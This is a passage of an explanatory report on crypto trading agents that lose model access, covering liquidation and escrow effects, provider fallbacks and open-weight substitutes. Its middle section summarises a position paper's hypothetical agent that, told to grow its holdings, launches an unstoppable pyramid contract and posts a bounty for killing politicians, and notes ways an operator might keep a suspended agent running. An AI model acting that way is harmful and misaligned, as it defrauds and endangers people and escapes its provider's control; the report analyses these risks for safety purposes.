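| Open trades | They gain or lose value, and the exchange can close them | Adjustments as the market moves |
| Scheduled code | It runs if no step needs model output | Any step that does |
| Social media accounts | Old posts stay up, and posts written in advance can still go out | New posts and replies |
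| Stored memory | The database keeps its contents | New entries, and any use of the old ones in decisions |

Revoking an API key does not affect the wallet's private key. In Virtuals' setup, the signer is kept in the password store of the operator's computer and works without a model, so the operator, or a thief who has taken over the computer, can still send transactions by hand.

A stranger can sometimes send the transaction that triggers a smart contract. On the Sui blockchain, for example, a trader can store an order to sell if the price falls below a chosen level. Anyone can trigger the order once that happens, according to Sui's *Take Profit Stop Loss*. The trader's agent can be offline at the time.

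Scheduled code that keeps running after model access ends may do harm. A script that moves 5% of the wallet into a lending pool every Monday will continue even after the pool becomes a bad place to keep money, because the model that might have detected the change is no longer available.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has $10,000 of USDC in its wallet. It has also bet that ether will rise, on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. The bet covers 10 ether at $2,000 each, with $4,000 of the agent's money as margin, so a 10% fall in ether would lose $2,000, or half the margin. A buyer on ACP has put $200 into escrow for a market report due within 24 hours. At noon on Monday, the model provider revokes the agent's only API key.

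An agent may show no change in the first minute after it loses model access. If it calls its model 12 times an hour, it might not make another call for five minutes. That call fails with error code 401, as does every retry with the same key. The agent's wallet, position and escrow haven't changed.

Over the first day, the position is the most urgent problem. Hyperliquid liquidates a position, meaning it closes it by force, when the margin left after losses falls below a minimum called the maintenance margin. This is between 1.25% and 16.7% of the position's value, depending on the asset, according to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*. Assume it is 2.5% here, or $500 at the starting price. The exchange's formula then gives:

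```
liquidation price = 2,000 − (4,000 − 500) / 10 / (1 − 0.025) ≈ 1,641
```

If ether fell by about 18%, the exchange would try to sell the whole position on the open market. A sale at that price would leave the agent with about $410 of its $4,000. If the price fell too fast for the sale to go through, a backstop vault could take over the position and all the remaining margin.

The $10,000 is safe from this because it isn't part of the margin. If the agent had deposited it on the exchange as shared margin for all its positions, ether could have fallen to about $615 before liquidation. By then the agent would have lost nearly all of the $14,000.

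A stop-loss order would help because the exchange carries it out without further instructions from the agent. According to Hyperliquid's *Order types*, a stop market order becomes an ordinary market order once the price reaches a chosen trigger. With a trigger at $1,850, the agent would lose about $1,500. It could lose more, because Hyperliquid warns that such orders can fill at a worse price in a thin or volatile market. A stop order with a price limit would not sell below that limit, but it might not sell at all.

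The report is due at noon on Tuesday. Under the draft standard by Crapis and colleagues, anyone can trigger a refund after that, and the $200 always goes back to the buyer. The evaluator can also reject the job earlier, which returns the money at once. A buyer who is also the evaluator therefore doesn't have to wait until Tuesday, but does have to notice that the agent is down.

In the standard's reference contract, the functions for submitting and approving work don't check whether the deadline has passed. If ACP's deployed contract works the same way and nobody has claimed the refund by Wednesday, the operator could still deliver the report and get paid. New customers face less risk because only the seller can set a price in the reference contract, so nobody can put money into escrow for a new job until the agent responds.

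The operator can close the position or add margin, move the USDC, and write the report without the agent. Virtuals Protocol describes its command-line program as a tool for "AI agents (or humans)", so the operator can submit the report with the same commands the agent would have used. But the operator has to notice the problem before the position is liquidated or the report's deadline passes.

After a month, the agent has missed 8,640 decisions. The $10,000 is still there if USDC has held its value and its issuer hasn't frozen it. The position may have been liquidated during a brief price move, even if ether is back at $2,000. If the agent has a token, trading fees may have added slightly to the wallet's balance.

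It is hard to say how much of any loss the cut-off caused. With access to its model, the agent might have sold at $1,900, or it might have bought more ether as the price fell and lost the $10,000 as well. The ElizaOS team itself thought that language models trade badly without human insight.

### The argument that crypto creates new harms

The agent in this example is harmless. But *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025), a position paper first posted in July 2025 and since revised, argues that crypto lets agents cause kinds of harm that they couldn't cause with an ordinary bank account.

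On a blockchain, generally nobody can freeze an account, reverse a payment or delete a smart contract. A bank can freeze accounts and reverse payments, and a government can order it to. Blockchain addresses don't carry their owners' names. Because a smart contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, strangers can do business without trusting each other.

An agent can also make mistakes, follow a criminal's orders or pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. In one real mishap described in the paper, an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank might have been able to reverse the payment.

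Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose operator tells it to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can take the contract down, a problem they call Autonomy. Nobody can trace it to the agent either, so nobody knows what to shut down or how many other agents are doing the same thing, a problem they call Anonymity. The agent then bets on the deaths of politicians and posts a bounty for killing them. In the problem they call Automaticity, the contract guarantees payment, which makes it easier to attract a killer who may not know that the employer is software.

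They accept that this picture has gaps. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and exchanges can identify customers who cash out. Some contracts have built-in escape hatches, and Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once. The administrator of the reference contract for ACP's own standard can also replace its code. But a harmful agent could avoid these controls by holding ether instead of USDC and writing its own contract.

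Another objection is that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents add risks of their own because they can operate at enormous scale, make errors, and may seek money as a step towards almost any other goal.

### Which harms a cut-off would prevent

What happens to the pyramid scheme depends mostly on when the provider revokes the key. If the provider revokes it before the agent has written the contract, there is no scheme. If it does so a week after launch, the agent can't promote the scheme, plan how to hide the proceeds or start another one, but the contract still takes money from anyone who sends it. The bounty also stays open, and Marino and Juels expect it could attract takers long after the agent has shut down.

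Cutting off an agent's model access can't undo payments it has already made. If Lobstar Wilde's provider had revoked the agent's API key one second after the transfer, the $450,000 would still have been gone.

Anonymity is a problem for the provider too. If a victim reports a wallet address, the provider may not be able to match it to the right customer unless the address also appears in the agent's prompts.

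Marino and Juels propose other defences, including tests before an agent's release, spending limits, human co-signatures and kill switches in smart contracts. A kill switch would complement a cut-off because it disables a contract that is already running, whereas the cut-off only prevents the next one. But somebody has to put the switch into the code before the contract goes live, and an agent planning a fraud has no reason to.

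The critics therefore seem right about the lasting harms. Once model access ends, a pyramid contract written by an agent is no harder to remove than one written by a person. Agents might change the number of such contracts, but there is little evidence on that so far because the paper's scenario is hypothetical and its real cases are a few mishaps.

### How a sudden cut-off hurts other people

In another version of the $200 job, the agent is the buyer and the evaluator, and a human-run research firm writes the report and submits it on time. Without a model, the agent can't read the report, so it neither approves nor rejects it. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the agent. The firm then gets nothing despite having done everything right, the agent may have both the report and the money, and the standard has no process for disputes. Under the standard's suggestions for reputation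 records, the expired job might count slightly against the agent for failing to evaluate the report, but the firm would still be unpaid.

Subscribers can also lose money. Sellers on ACP can offer subscriptions lasting 7 to 90 days. A customer might pay $50 with the first job and get the rest of the month's jobs free. If the agent loses its model after the first job, the escrow contract has already paid out and holds no money to refund for the later jobs.

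The people whose money the agent manages might not know that nobody is watching their positions. Traders on the other side can also be affected. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* describes how Hyperliquid closes a failed position against opposing traders when neither an open-market sale nor the backstop vault can absorb it. Those traders' profitable positions then close earlier than they wanted. One $20,000 position is very unlikely to cause this, but thousands of agents with similar positions and the same model provider conceivably could. There is no known case of it.

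### What an orderly wind-down would take

Most of a wind-down doesn't need a model. The operator can write ordinary code in advance to hide the agent's services from new buyers, cancel its open orders, and close or shrink its leveraged positions. The difficult part is getting that code to run at the right moment.

Exchanges already have a tool for traders whose software fails. With Kraken's *Dead man's switch*, the trader's program sets a 60-second timer and resets it every 15 to 20 seconds. If the program stops resetting the timer, it runs out and the exchange cancels all the trader's orders. Hyperliquid has a similar feature, according to the blockchain infrastructure company Chainstack.

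This switch can easily fail to trigger when the agent loses access to its model. The runtime is still healthy, so it keeps resetting the timer while every call to the model fails. To prevent this, the operator would have to make each reset depend on a recent successful answer from the model. The switch also only cancels orders, so it leaves the leveraged position open and might cancel the stop-loss protecting it.

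The ACP standard by Crapis and colleagues has no function that lets a seller who can't finish a job return the money. The seller can only ask the evaluator to reject the job or wait for the deadline. For work already submitted, a participant in the standard's online discussion proposed a partial fix. The evaluator's service would post its verdict to a smart contract as soon as it had one, and anyone could then trigger the payment or refund, even if the service had gone offline. This would protect verdicts the model had already reached, but work that hadn't been evaluated would still need an evaluator.

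It is unclear who gets paid first if the agent is short of money. 小白 points out that Virtuals' documentation doesn't cover an agent that has taken on several jobs and can't fund them all.

Even a day's notice from the provider would let an honest operator close positions and finish jobs, but it would also let the operator of a pyramid scheme collect another day's deposits and move the money. Notice makes sense when a provider is retiring a model or changing its prices, but much less sense when it suspects fraud. The hard cases are suspensions in which the provider mistakes an honest operator for a fraudster.

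### Pause or permanent disablement

In the worked example, revoking the key only pauses the agent. Its wallet, signer, instructions and memory are intact, and it can resume when the operator supplies a working key. Customers will find it at the same wallet address.

When model access returns, an agent may resume with outdated information. The runtime will fetch new prices and balances, but the agent's memory might still contain a plan for a position that no longer exists. If its marketplace listener kept running, the agent will also have a backlog of events, some for expired jobs. Someone should check the status of those jobs before the model starts processing the backlog.

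A pause becomes permanent when nobody can or will restart the agent. The operator may have lost interest or lost access to the server. If the server bill goes unpaid, the hosting company may delete the agent's memory. On Virtuals, the agent's creator can approve a new signer if the old one is lost, but if the creator loses the key that controls the wallet, nobody else can recover the money.

The model provider can start the pause, but whether it ends usually depends on the operator. The agent in the example has $10,000, which would buy a lot of inference, but without a model it can't decide to buy any. Unless the operator has already programmed a fallback, the money will stay in the wallet until a person retrieves it.

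## How an agent changes provider and what the change costs

An operator can restore a cut-off agent by changing its configuration by hand, or can set up a fallback in advance so that ordinary code sends the request to another model when the first one fails. Both methods require an account with a second company, an API key and enough credit to pay for requests. The operator can arrange these after the cut-off if making the change by hand, but a fallback only works if they are already in place.

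### Changing provider by hand

To move an agent in the newer Eliza app from Claude to an OpenAI model, the operator adds an OpenAI key and edits the line that names the primary model. The operator can also type `/model openai/gpt-5` in a chat with the agent, according to elizaOS. The agent's wallet and token do not change.

Changing the default model takes about two to five minutes, including redeploying the service, according to GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a set of instructions for the engineers who run GitLab's AI features. That assumes an engineer with the right permissions is already working on it. A small operator first has to notice the failure, and may then have to open an account, pass an identity check and add credit. If the API key stops working while the operator is asleep, the agent can be down all night.

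Only someone who controls the agent's configuration can make the change, so token holders normally can't make it for an operator who has disappeared.

### ElizaOS's fallback list

In the Eliza app, the operator can list fallbacks after the primary model. One of elizaOS's sample configurations amounts to this:

```
primary:    anthropic/claude-sonnet-4.6
fallbacks:  openai/gpt-5
            groq/openai/gpt-oss-120b
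```

If Claude is unavailable, the app tries OpenAI's GPT-5. If that fails too, it tries gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI developed and Groq runs on its own servers. Each provider requires its own key, so this operator needs accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Groq. The OpenAI account also needs credit to work as a backup.

elizaOS gives three reasons why a model might be unavailable: a rate limit, an outage or a billing issue. It doesn't mention a revoked key or a withdrawn model. It is also unclear how the fallback list gets from the app to the runtime. elizaOS explains how the app passes on the name of the primary model at start-up, but not what it does with the rest of the list.

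The older developer documentation describes fallback through the priorities that plugins give their handlers. elizaOS illustrates it with a sample version of `useModel`, which works roughly like this:

```
for each provider, highest priority first:
    call its handler and return the answer
    on any error, log a warning and go to the next provider
if no provider is left, report that none is available
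```

The sample code treats all errors alike, so a revoked key would trigger a switch. But elizaOS's *Runtime* describes a runtime that sorts the handlers by priority and picks the top one, and it doesn't mention a second attempt. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the released version of elizaOS tries another handler after an error, and whether a revoked key would count as an error.

An operator can test the fallback from Anthropic to OpenAI in a few minutes by changing one character of the Anthropic key on a test agent, which produces the same 401 error as a revoked key. If the fallback works, the log should show an error from Anthropic and the agent should get its answer from OpenAI. The test agent shouldn't have access to the real wallet.

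The fallback list probably doesn't work as written in Eliza Cloud mode. In that mode the app removes the direct plugins for Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fallback that names OpenAI would presumably have no handler to call.

### What triggers a switch in OpenClaw and Hermes

OpenClaw and Hermes are general-purpose agents rather than crypto frameworks, but their documentation is more specific about errors. The table compares OpenClaw's *Model failover* and Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, which covers Hermes, with ElizaOS's description of its fallback list.

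| Failure | ElizaOS's list | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Switches | Switches after up to 10 attempts | Switches after retries |
| Server outage | Switches | Switches after up to eight retries | Switches after retries |
| Unpaid bill or no credit | Switches | Switches | Not listed separately for the main model |
| Revoked key | Not mentioned | Switches | Switches at once |
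| Withdrawn model | Not mentioned | Switches | Switches at once |
| Refusal by the model | Not mentioned | Normally ends the turn | Shows the refusal and doesn't switch |

After a rate limit, OpenClaw normally waits at most 30 seconds before each retry, so nine waits take no more than four and a half minutes unless the provider asks for longer. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes could spend most of a cycle waiting before it tries the backup.

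OpenClaw hasn't always switched providers after a key was revoked. Wu Long's *When Your Fallback Chain Doesn't Fall Back* describes a bug report in which the agent kept retrying a provider that had rejected its key. The retries could continue for 600 seconds, until the session timed out, even though a working backup was next in the list. OpenClaw's documentation now lists rejected keys as a trigger for switching, so its developers have presumably fixed the bug.

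Warlock.js' *Recipe — Provider fallback across OpenAI and Anthropic* deliberately doesn't switch providers when an API key is bad, because it assumes the backup would fail in the same way. That is a good reason not to resend an oversized prompt, but a revoked OpenAI key has no effect on an Anthropic key. An agent with this fallback would stop after an OpenAI ban even if its operator had a funded Anthropic account. Salesforce's Agentforce switches to a second provider after any error code in the 400s or 500s, which includes errors from revoked keys and withdrawn models.

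An operator can also turn off a fallback by accident. An OpenClaw agent with its own primary model doesn't use the shared fallback list, so it has no fallback unless the operator gives it a separate list. An operator who sets up shared fallbacks and then picks a better model for the trading agent might leave only that agent without one. In Hermes, a scheduled job that specifies its provider or model never switches to the fallback list, which matters because trading agents often run on a schedule.

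Both programs return to the primary model on the next turn, when a new message or task arrives. OpenClaw disables a revoked key for ten minutes and can then try it again, because providers sometimes report a valid key as invalid during an outage. If a provider reverses a wrongful suspension and the old key works again, the agent can return to its usual model without help. In ElizaOS's sample documentation, the runtime instead keeps using the provider that last succeeded until the session ends.

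Switching providers mid-task could make an agent trade twice. Suppose the model orders a $500 swap, the swap goes through, and the next request to the model fails. If the software restarts the whole task with a backup model, the backup may order the same swap again. OpenClaw switches only if it has evidence that repeating the attempt is safe, and it tells the agent to check interrupted actions before repeating them. ElizaOS's sample loop is less prone to this problem because it repeats only one request for text, not the actions before it.

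OpenClaw and Hermes handle refusals differently from outages. Neither normally sends a refused request to an unrelated model, although OpenClaw supports a few setups in which Anthropic or OpenAI responds to a refusal by using another model. OpenAI can also stop a conversation because the agent may have misunderstood its task. OpenClaw then stops work in that conversation and holds any queued messages. With an ordinary OpenAI API key, OpenClaw has no button to continue, so an unattended agent could be stuck until a person intervenes.

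### Claude twice, or Claude and an OpenAI model

The choice of backup matters as much as what triggers the switch. A short list in ElizaOS's documentation names the same model twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first from Anthropic directly and then through OpenRouter. The operator needs an account and a balance with each company. Replacing the OpenRouter entry with an OpenAI model also requires two accounts but protects against different failures. The table assumes that the software recognises the error and that both accounts have credit.

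| Event | Claude, then Claude through OpenRouter | Claude, then an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends the operator's account | Probably keeps working | Keeps working |
| Anthropic's own servers fail | Keeps working if OpenRouter can get Claude from another host | Keeps working |
| Anthropic withdraws the model | Stops | Keeps working |
| A government orders Anthropic to withdraw the model | Stops | Keeps working, unless the order also covers the OpenAI model |
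| Both companies in the list act against the operator | Stops | Stops |

Listing Claude twice, once through Anthropic and once through OpenRouter, lets the agent keep the model its operator has tested. This helps when the problem is with one account, such as a leaked key, a spending cap or a mistaken suspension like Belo's. But if Anthropic suspended the operator for breaking its rules, using Claude through OpenRouter could be another breach, and Anthropic could ask OpenRouter to remove the agent.

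This list wouldn't have helped an agent that used Fable 5 in June 2026, because a second route can't reach a model that has been withdrawn. An agent with an OpenAI model as its backup could have kept running.

An operator can also give the whole list of models to a gateway. Vercel lets customers name several models in one request, tries them in order, moving to the next after any error, and charges for the one that completes the request. The operator then needs only one account, key and balance. If Vercel closed the account, though, the agent would lose access to every model on the list.

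A longer list of fallbacks can cover more cases. An operator could put Claude first, Claude through OpenRouter second and an OpenAI model third, so that the agent changes model only when it can't reach Claude by either route. This may not work within a single turn in Hermes. Nous Research says Hermes tries its fallbacks in order but switches only once per turn. If that limit applies to the whole list and the Claude model is withdrawn, both Claude entries would fail and the agent wouldn't reach the OpenAI model in that turn.

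### Two routes can fail for the same reason

A second provider seems to offer a great deal of protection if the two cut-offs are unrelated. As an illustration, suppose each route has a 5% chance of a cut-off in a given year. These are not estimates of the real risk. If the two routes are independent, the chance of losing both in the year is:

```
0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%
```

That is 1 in 400. But now suppose that 2 of each route's 5 percentage points come from a cause that would cut off both. The remaining 3 points are independent, so the chance becomes approximately:

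```
0.02 + (0.03 × 0.03) = 0.0209, or about 2.1%
```

The risk is more than eight times as high, although each route is as reliable as before. The second account is still worth having, since it reduces the risk from 5% to 2.1%. A third account with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 2.0%, because the shared cause would cut off all three. A third route that the shared cause couldn't reach, with its own independent 5% risk, would reduce it to about 0.1%.

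A shared cause matters even more for an agent that needs only one working route at a time. An agent that loses Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October has lost both within the year, but it may never have to stop. If each cut-off lasts two weeks and their timing is random, two in the same year have about an 8% chance of overlapping, because they must start within two weeks of each other. The risk that independent cut-offs leave the agent with no route therefore falls from 0.25% to about 0.02%. The 2% risk from a shared cause doesn't fall, because a shared cause cuts off both providers at once.

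Some problems that could cut off access to both providers start with the operator. If an agent defrauds people, its victims could complain to both companies. If one bank card pays for both accounts, an expired card could eventually stop both. If both API keys are on the same server, an intruder could steal them together. Other problems are outside the operator's control. For example, a government could restrict models from several companies in the same month, as the US government did to some extent in June.

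Nobody has published enough data to replace the 2 points with a measured figure. An operator can still remove some obvious shared causes, for example by paying for the two accounts from different sources and having the software warn a person after the first switch. Without a warning, the agent could run on its backup for months, and the operator would not learn that the main account had closed until the backup failed too.

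### What does not carry over to another model

The new model normally receives the same character file, balances and market data as the old one. How it uses them may be different.

Operators often develop a prompt by trial and error on one model. Another model might respond differently to details such as the position of DX Research Group's sentence about trading fees. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, recommends rechecking every prompt after changing models, because the new model may follow instructions more strictly or apply safety limits more aggressively.

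Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each have their own format for requests and answers, including the tool calls an agent can use to ask for a trade. A tool call is a structured message that names a function, such as `swap`, and supplies its inputs, such as 500 USDC and ether. elizaOS lists five formats that the Eliza app supports, two of them from OpenAI, and has settings for smaller variations, such as the name of the field that limits an answer's length. The plugins handle most of these differences. A developer who wrote code directly for Anthropic's API would have to rewrite that code or put a translation layer in front of it.

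The agent's own code may reject even a valid answer from a backup model. DX Research Group's software accepted only "buy", "sell" or "observe". It would reject "I'd recommend buying a small amount", and the agent would do nothing. An outsider might think the fallback had worked and the agent had decided to wait.

A replacement model may refuse to promote a token that the old model had written posts about for months, or it may write things the old model refused to write. Refusals don't normally trigger a fallback, so a backup model that refuses a routine task can leave the agent stuck even though its account is in good standing.

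Embeddings are harder to replace than text generation. An agent that moves all its work from OpenAI to Anthropic loses memory search, because Anthropic's plugin doesn't produce embeddings. Developers still had this problem in January 2026, when an agent with only an Anthropic key failed with the error "No handler found for delegate type: TEXT_EMBEDDING", according to elizaOS. The recommended fix was to add an OpenAI key, but that doesn't help an operator who has lost their OpenAI account.

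When an agent moves to another embedding model, the operator has to run the text of its stored memories through the new model, because two embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) are comparable only if the same model produced them. If the old and new lists have the same length, the comparison still runs, but the results are meaningless. According to elizaOS, the runtime checks the length at start-up and makes sure the database can store it, but this doesn't convert existing memories. Converting 6,000 short memories would probably take minutes, if the agent has kept the original text.

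Automatic fallback is therefore a poor choice for embeddings. The loop in ElizaOS's sample code applies to every type of model, including embedding models. If OpenAI failed for an hour and another service took over, the agent would search its old memories with incompatible embeddings and store new memories that its usual model couldn't search later. Going without memory search for that hour would be safer.

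A fine-tuned model has had extra training on an operator's own examples. If the operator fine-tuned a company's closed model through its API, the fine-tuned model stays on the company's servers, and the operator loses it if the company cuts off access. An operator who has a copy of the examples elsewhere can use them to train another model, but has to pay for the training and test the result. An operator who fine-tuned an open-weight model and kept the parameters can run it on other hardware.

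An agent that switches providers also loses the benefit of the first provider's cache. Many providers store prompt text they have already processed and charge less when the agent sends it again. Nous Research puts the discount at roughly 75–90%. A long history that costs 1 cent to read with the discount costs 4 to 10 cents without it. The agent pays the full price on its first request to the backup, and may pay it again when it returns to the main model. An agent that calls its model only every five minutes might lose less, because the stored text may expire between calls anyway.

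The backup model may also accept shorter prompts than the main one, so the conversation history may not fit. OpenClaw doesn't normally try another model after that kind of error. Hermes uses a separate model to summarise long conversations. If no provider is available for this, Hermes drops the middle of the conversation without a summary. In a trading agent, the missing part might include the reason for opening a position.

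### How much performance changes

The experiments below cover chess puzzles, conversations, online shopping and programming, and none tested a crypto trading agent. They are therefore better evidence about the kinds of problem to expect than about how much money an agent would gain or lose.

A prompt optimised for one model can improve another model's results, but an operator can't assume that it will. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 combinations in which a prompt optimised for one model was used with another. The second model solved more puzzles than it had with its original prompt in 31 combinations, fewer in 16 and the same number in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using prompts optimised for a different model reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

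Rules in a prompt seem to carry over fairly well from one model to another. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same agent role and measured how often they kept to its rules under pressure. Gemma did so 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. A 3-point difference that would be small for a chatbot's tone of voice is large for a rule such as "never put more than $500 into one trade". That is a reason to enforce such rules in ordinary code, which stays the same whichever model the agent uses.

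A backup model also has to continue from a history that another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this with nine models from several companies. One model wrote the earlier turns of a conversation and another wrote the last. The researchers compared the result with a conversation the second model had written alone.

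On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the effect of switching models mid-conversation ranged from a fall of about 8 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 13. The largest gain came when the small GPT-5 nano continued a conversation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun. Only a quarter of the 72 combinations showed a statistically significant change, and the switches from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2, which are similar to the first switch in ElizaOS's sample list, were not among them. These figures exclude any further change caused by the difference in ability between the two models.

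Longer tasks produced larger effects. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through 500 programming tasks, pairing a cheap model with an expensive one from the same company and testing the switch in both directions. The two directions have slightly different baselines because some tasks ended before a switch. The results for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 follow.

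| Switch | Cheap model alone | After the switch | Expensive model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% solved, $0.40 per task | 69.2%, $1.61 | 79.2%, $0.72 |
| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% solved, $0.41 per task | 65.6%, $0.51 | 75.8%, $0.85 |

When Opus took over from Haiku, it solved fewer tasks than it would have solved alone and cost more than twice as much. Starting again with Opus solved more tasks and was cheaper, even including the cost of Haiku's abandoned work. In another test, the second model received the edited files without the record of how the first model had produced them. With OpenAI's pair of models, deleting the record raised the success rate from 67.5% to 79.7% when the stronger model took over. When the weaker model took over, deleting the record made the results worse, because the weaker model benefited from the stronger one's notes.

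*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across separate sessions, a setup closer to how an on-chain agent works. The agents shopped online, planned trips and searched the web, with later tasks depending on earlier ones. A large Qwen model normally checked its budget and verified its choices more often than a small one. After inheriting the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. The small model likewise picked up good habits from the large one's history.

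Replacing the full history with summaries helped only when the large model took over from the small one. The large model's average success rate rose from 23.7% to 29.9%, still lower than with its own history. When the small model took over from the large one, summaries cut its success rate from 28.6% to 14.7%.

These results suggest that an on-chain agent should pass its full history to a weaker backup, since the history contains useful examples. Switching back to the main model may be riskier. After two weeks on a weak backup, the agent's memory could contain thousands of poorly reasoned decisions, which the main model might imitate. It would be sensible to summarise the backup's reasoning and keep the record of trades, though nobody in these studies tested this on an agent with a wallet.

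### Preparing for a change in advance

Operators have to change models from time to time even if nobody cuts them off. According to *AI Assurance*, providers retire a model within 12 to 18 months of its general release, so a backup can disappear before the agent needs it. GPT-5, a fallback in ElizaOS's sample list, came out in August 2025 and has already reached the age when providers often retire models.

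Moving a large application to a new model takes far longer than editing a line of configuration. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that developers at the software company Tursio needed a couple of months to move their prompts the first time. They then cut the work to a couple of weeks by writing a set of tests and repeatedly correcting only the prompts that failed, until everything passed. A trading agent with one main prompt should take less time to move, but an operator who starts after the provider cuts off access has to do the work with positions open.

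Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a backup model before relying on it. For an agent that makes 288 decisions a day, the operator could send a week's 2,016 prompts to the backup without signing any trades, which would cost about $20 at 1 cent per prompt. The operator could then count the malformed answers and refusals, and look at the decisions where the two models disagreed. This would show whether the backup can do the job at all, though one week of prices is too little to judge which model trades better. Repeating the test every few months would also reveal an expired key, an empty balance or a retired model.

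## Open-weight models and decentralized hosting as substitutes

An open-weight model is a stronger backup than an account with another company, because that company could also close the account or withdraw its model. Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the parameters, anyone can keep a copy that the developer can't delete. But somebody still has to run the model, and whoever owns the machines can refuse to.

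An operator can run an open-weight model in four ways. Most of the examples below use GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because people have run it in all four ways. According to Vultr, a GPU rental company, GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters and is available under the permissive MIT licence.

| Substitute | Who runs the model | Who can still refuse service |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial host | A company that sells inference on open-weight models | The host |
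| Rented GPUs | The operator, on a cloud company's machines | The cloud company |
| Operator's own machine | The operator | No model or hosting company |
| Network of independent GPU owners | Many people's machines working together | Whoever admits customers and machines, and sometimes a single GPU owner |

### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on an index of AI benchmarks. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

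This gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November, and it then fell another 29 days behind even though its performance did not decline. An operator who downloads a model and never replaces it falls further behind in the same way.

The gap is wider in some subjects, including cybersecurity, which matters to an agent that checks smart contracts for flaws before depositing money. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Across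 all subjects, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first months of 2026.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that public questions can end up in a model's training data. An agent's prompts contain current prices and the agent's own holdings, which makes them more like private questions, so the estimate of eight to ten months may be more relevant to agents.

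The gap may also widen soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported after Fable 5.2's release that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It cited tighter US export controls on chips and better defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

None of these tests measures whether a model trades well. A three-month gap means Kimi can do roughly what the best closed model could do in early September, at least on the tasks in the index. A similar open model might be good enough for an agent that worked acceptably with that closed model. But trading is competitive, so an agent that profits by spotting mispriced tokens first could lose its whole advantage to a rival with a slightly better model. The gap might not matter for an agent that moves deposits between lending pools.

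An average can also understate the gap on long tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model 27. DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 per attempt, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Trading agents that carry out plans with many steps might show a similar pattern.

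Average benchmark scores are even less informative about a social media agent, because its followers may care about its sense of humour, which tests of mathematics and programming don't measure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation. Checking a wallet every few minutes fits that description better than inventing a trading strategy.

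### Crypto agents that already use open-weight models

The best-documented open-weight deployment is DX Research Group's, which ran on a Qwen model. It shows that an open-weight model can run a trading agent at scale, but it doesn't show that the model trades as well as a closed one would. Agents on GAME also use open-weight models, but Virtuals controls the service.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts on X helped make a memecoin famous in late 2024, is a less clear example. Press reports describe it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's open-weight Llama, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, has reportedly controlled its wallet, so it depends on him for its transactions.

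Agents built on fine-tuned models have a particular reason to use open weights. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and customers' existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. A downloaded copy of a fine-tuned Llama model has no such end date.

### What each option costs

Suppose an agent calls its model 1,000 times a day, with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each time. These tokens are pieces of text, not crypto tokens, and average about three-quarters of an English word, so each prompt is around 3,750 words long. In 30 days the agent uses 150 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens.

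For a top closed model, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, pairing new, record-high benchmarks*, gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For an open-weight model, Phala's *Z.ai* page lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 and $4.40. The monthly bills are:

```
Claude Fable 5.2:   150 × $8    + 15 × $40    = $1,800
GLM-5.2 at Phala:   150 × $1.40 + 15 × $4.40  =   $276
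```

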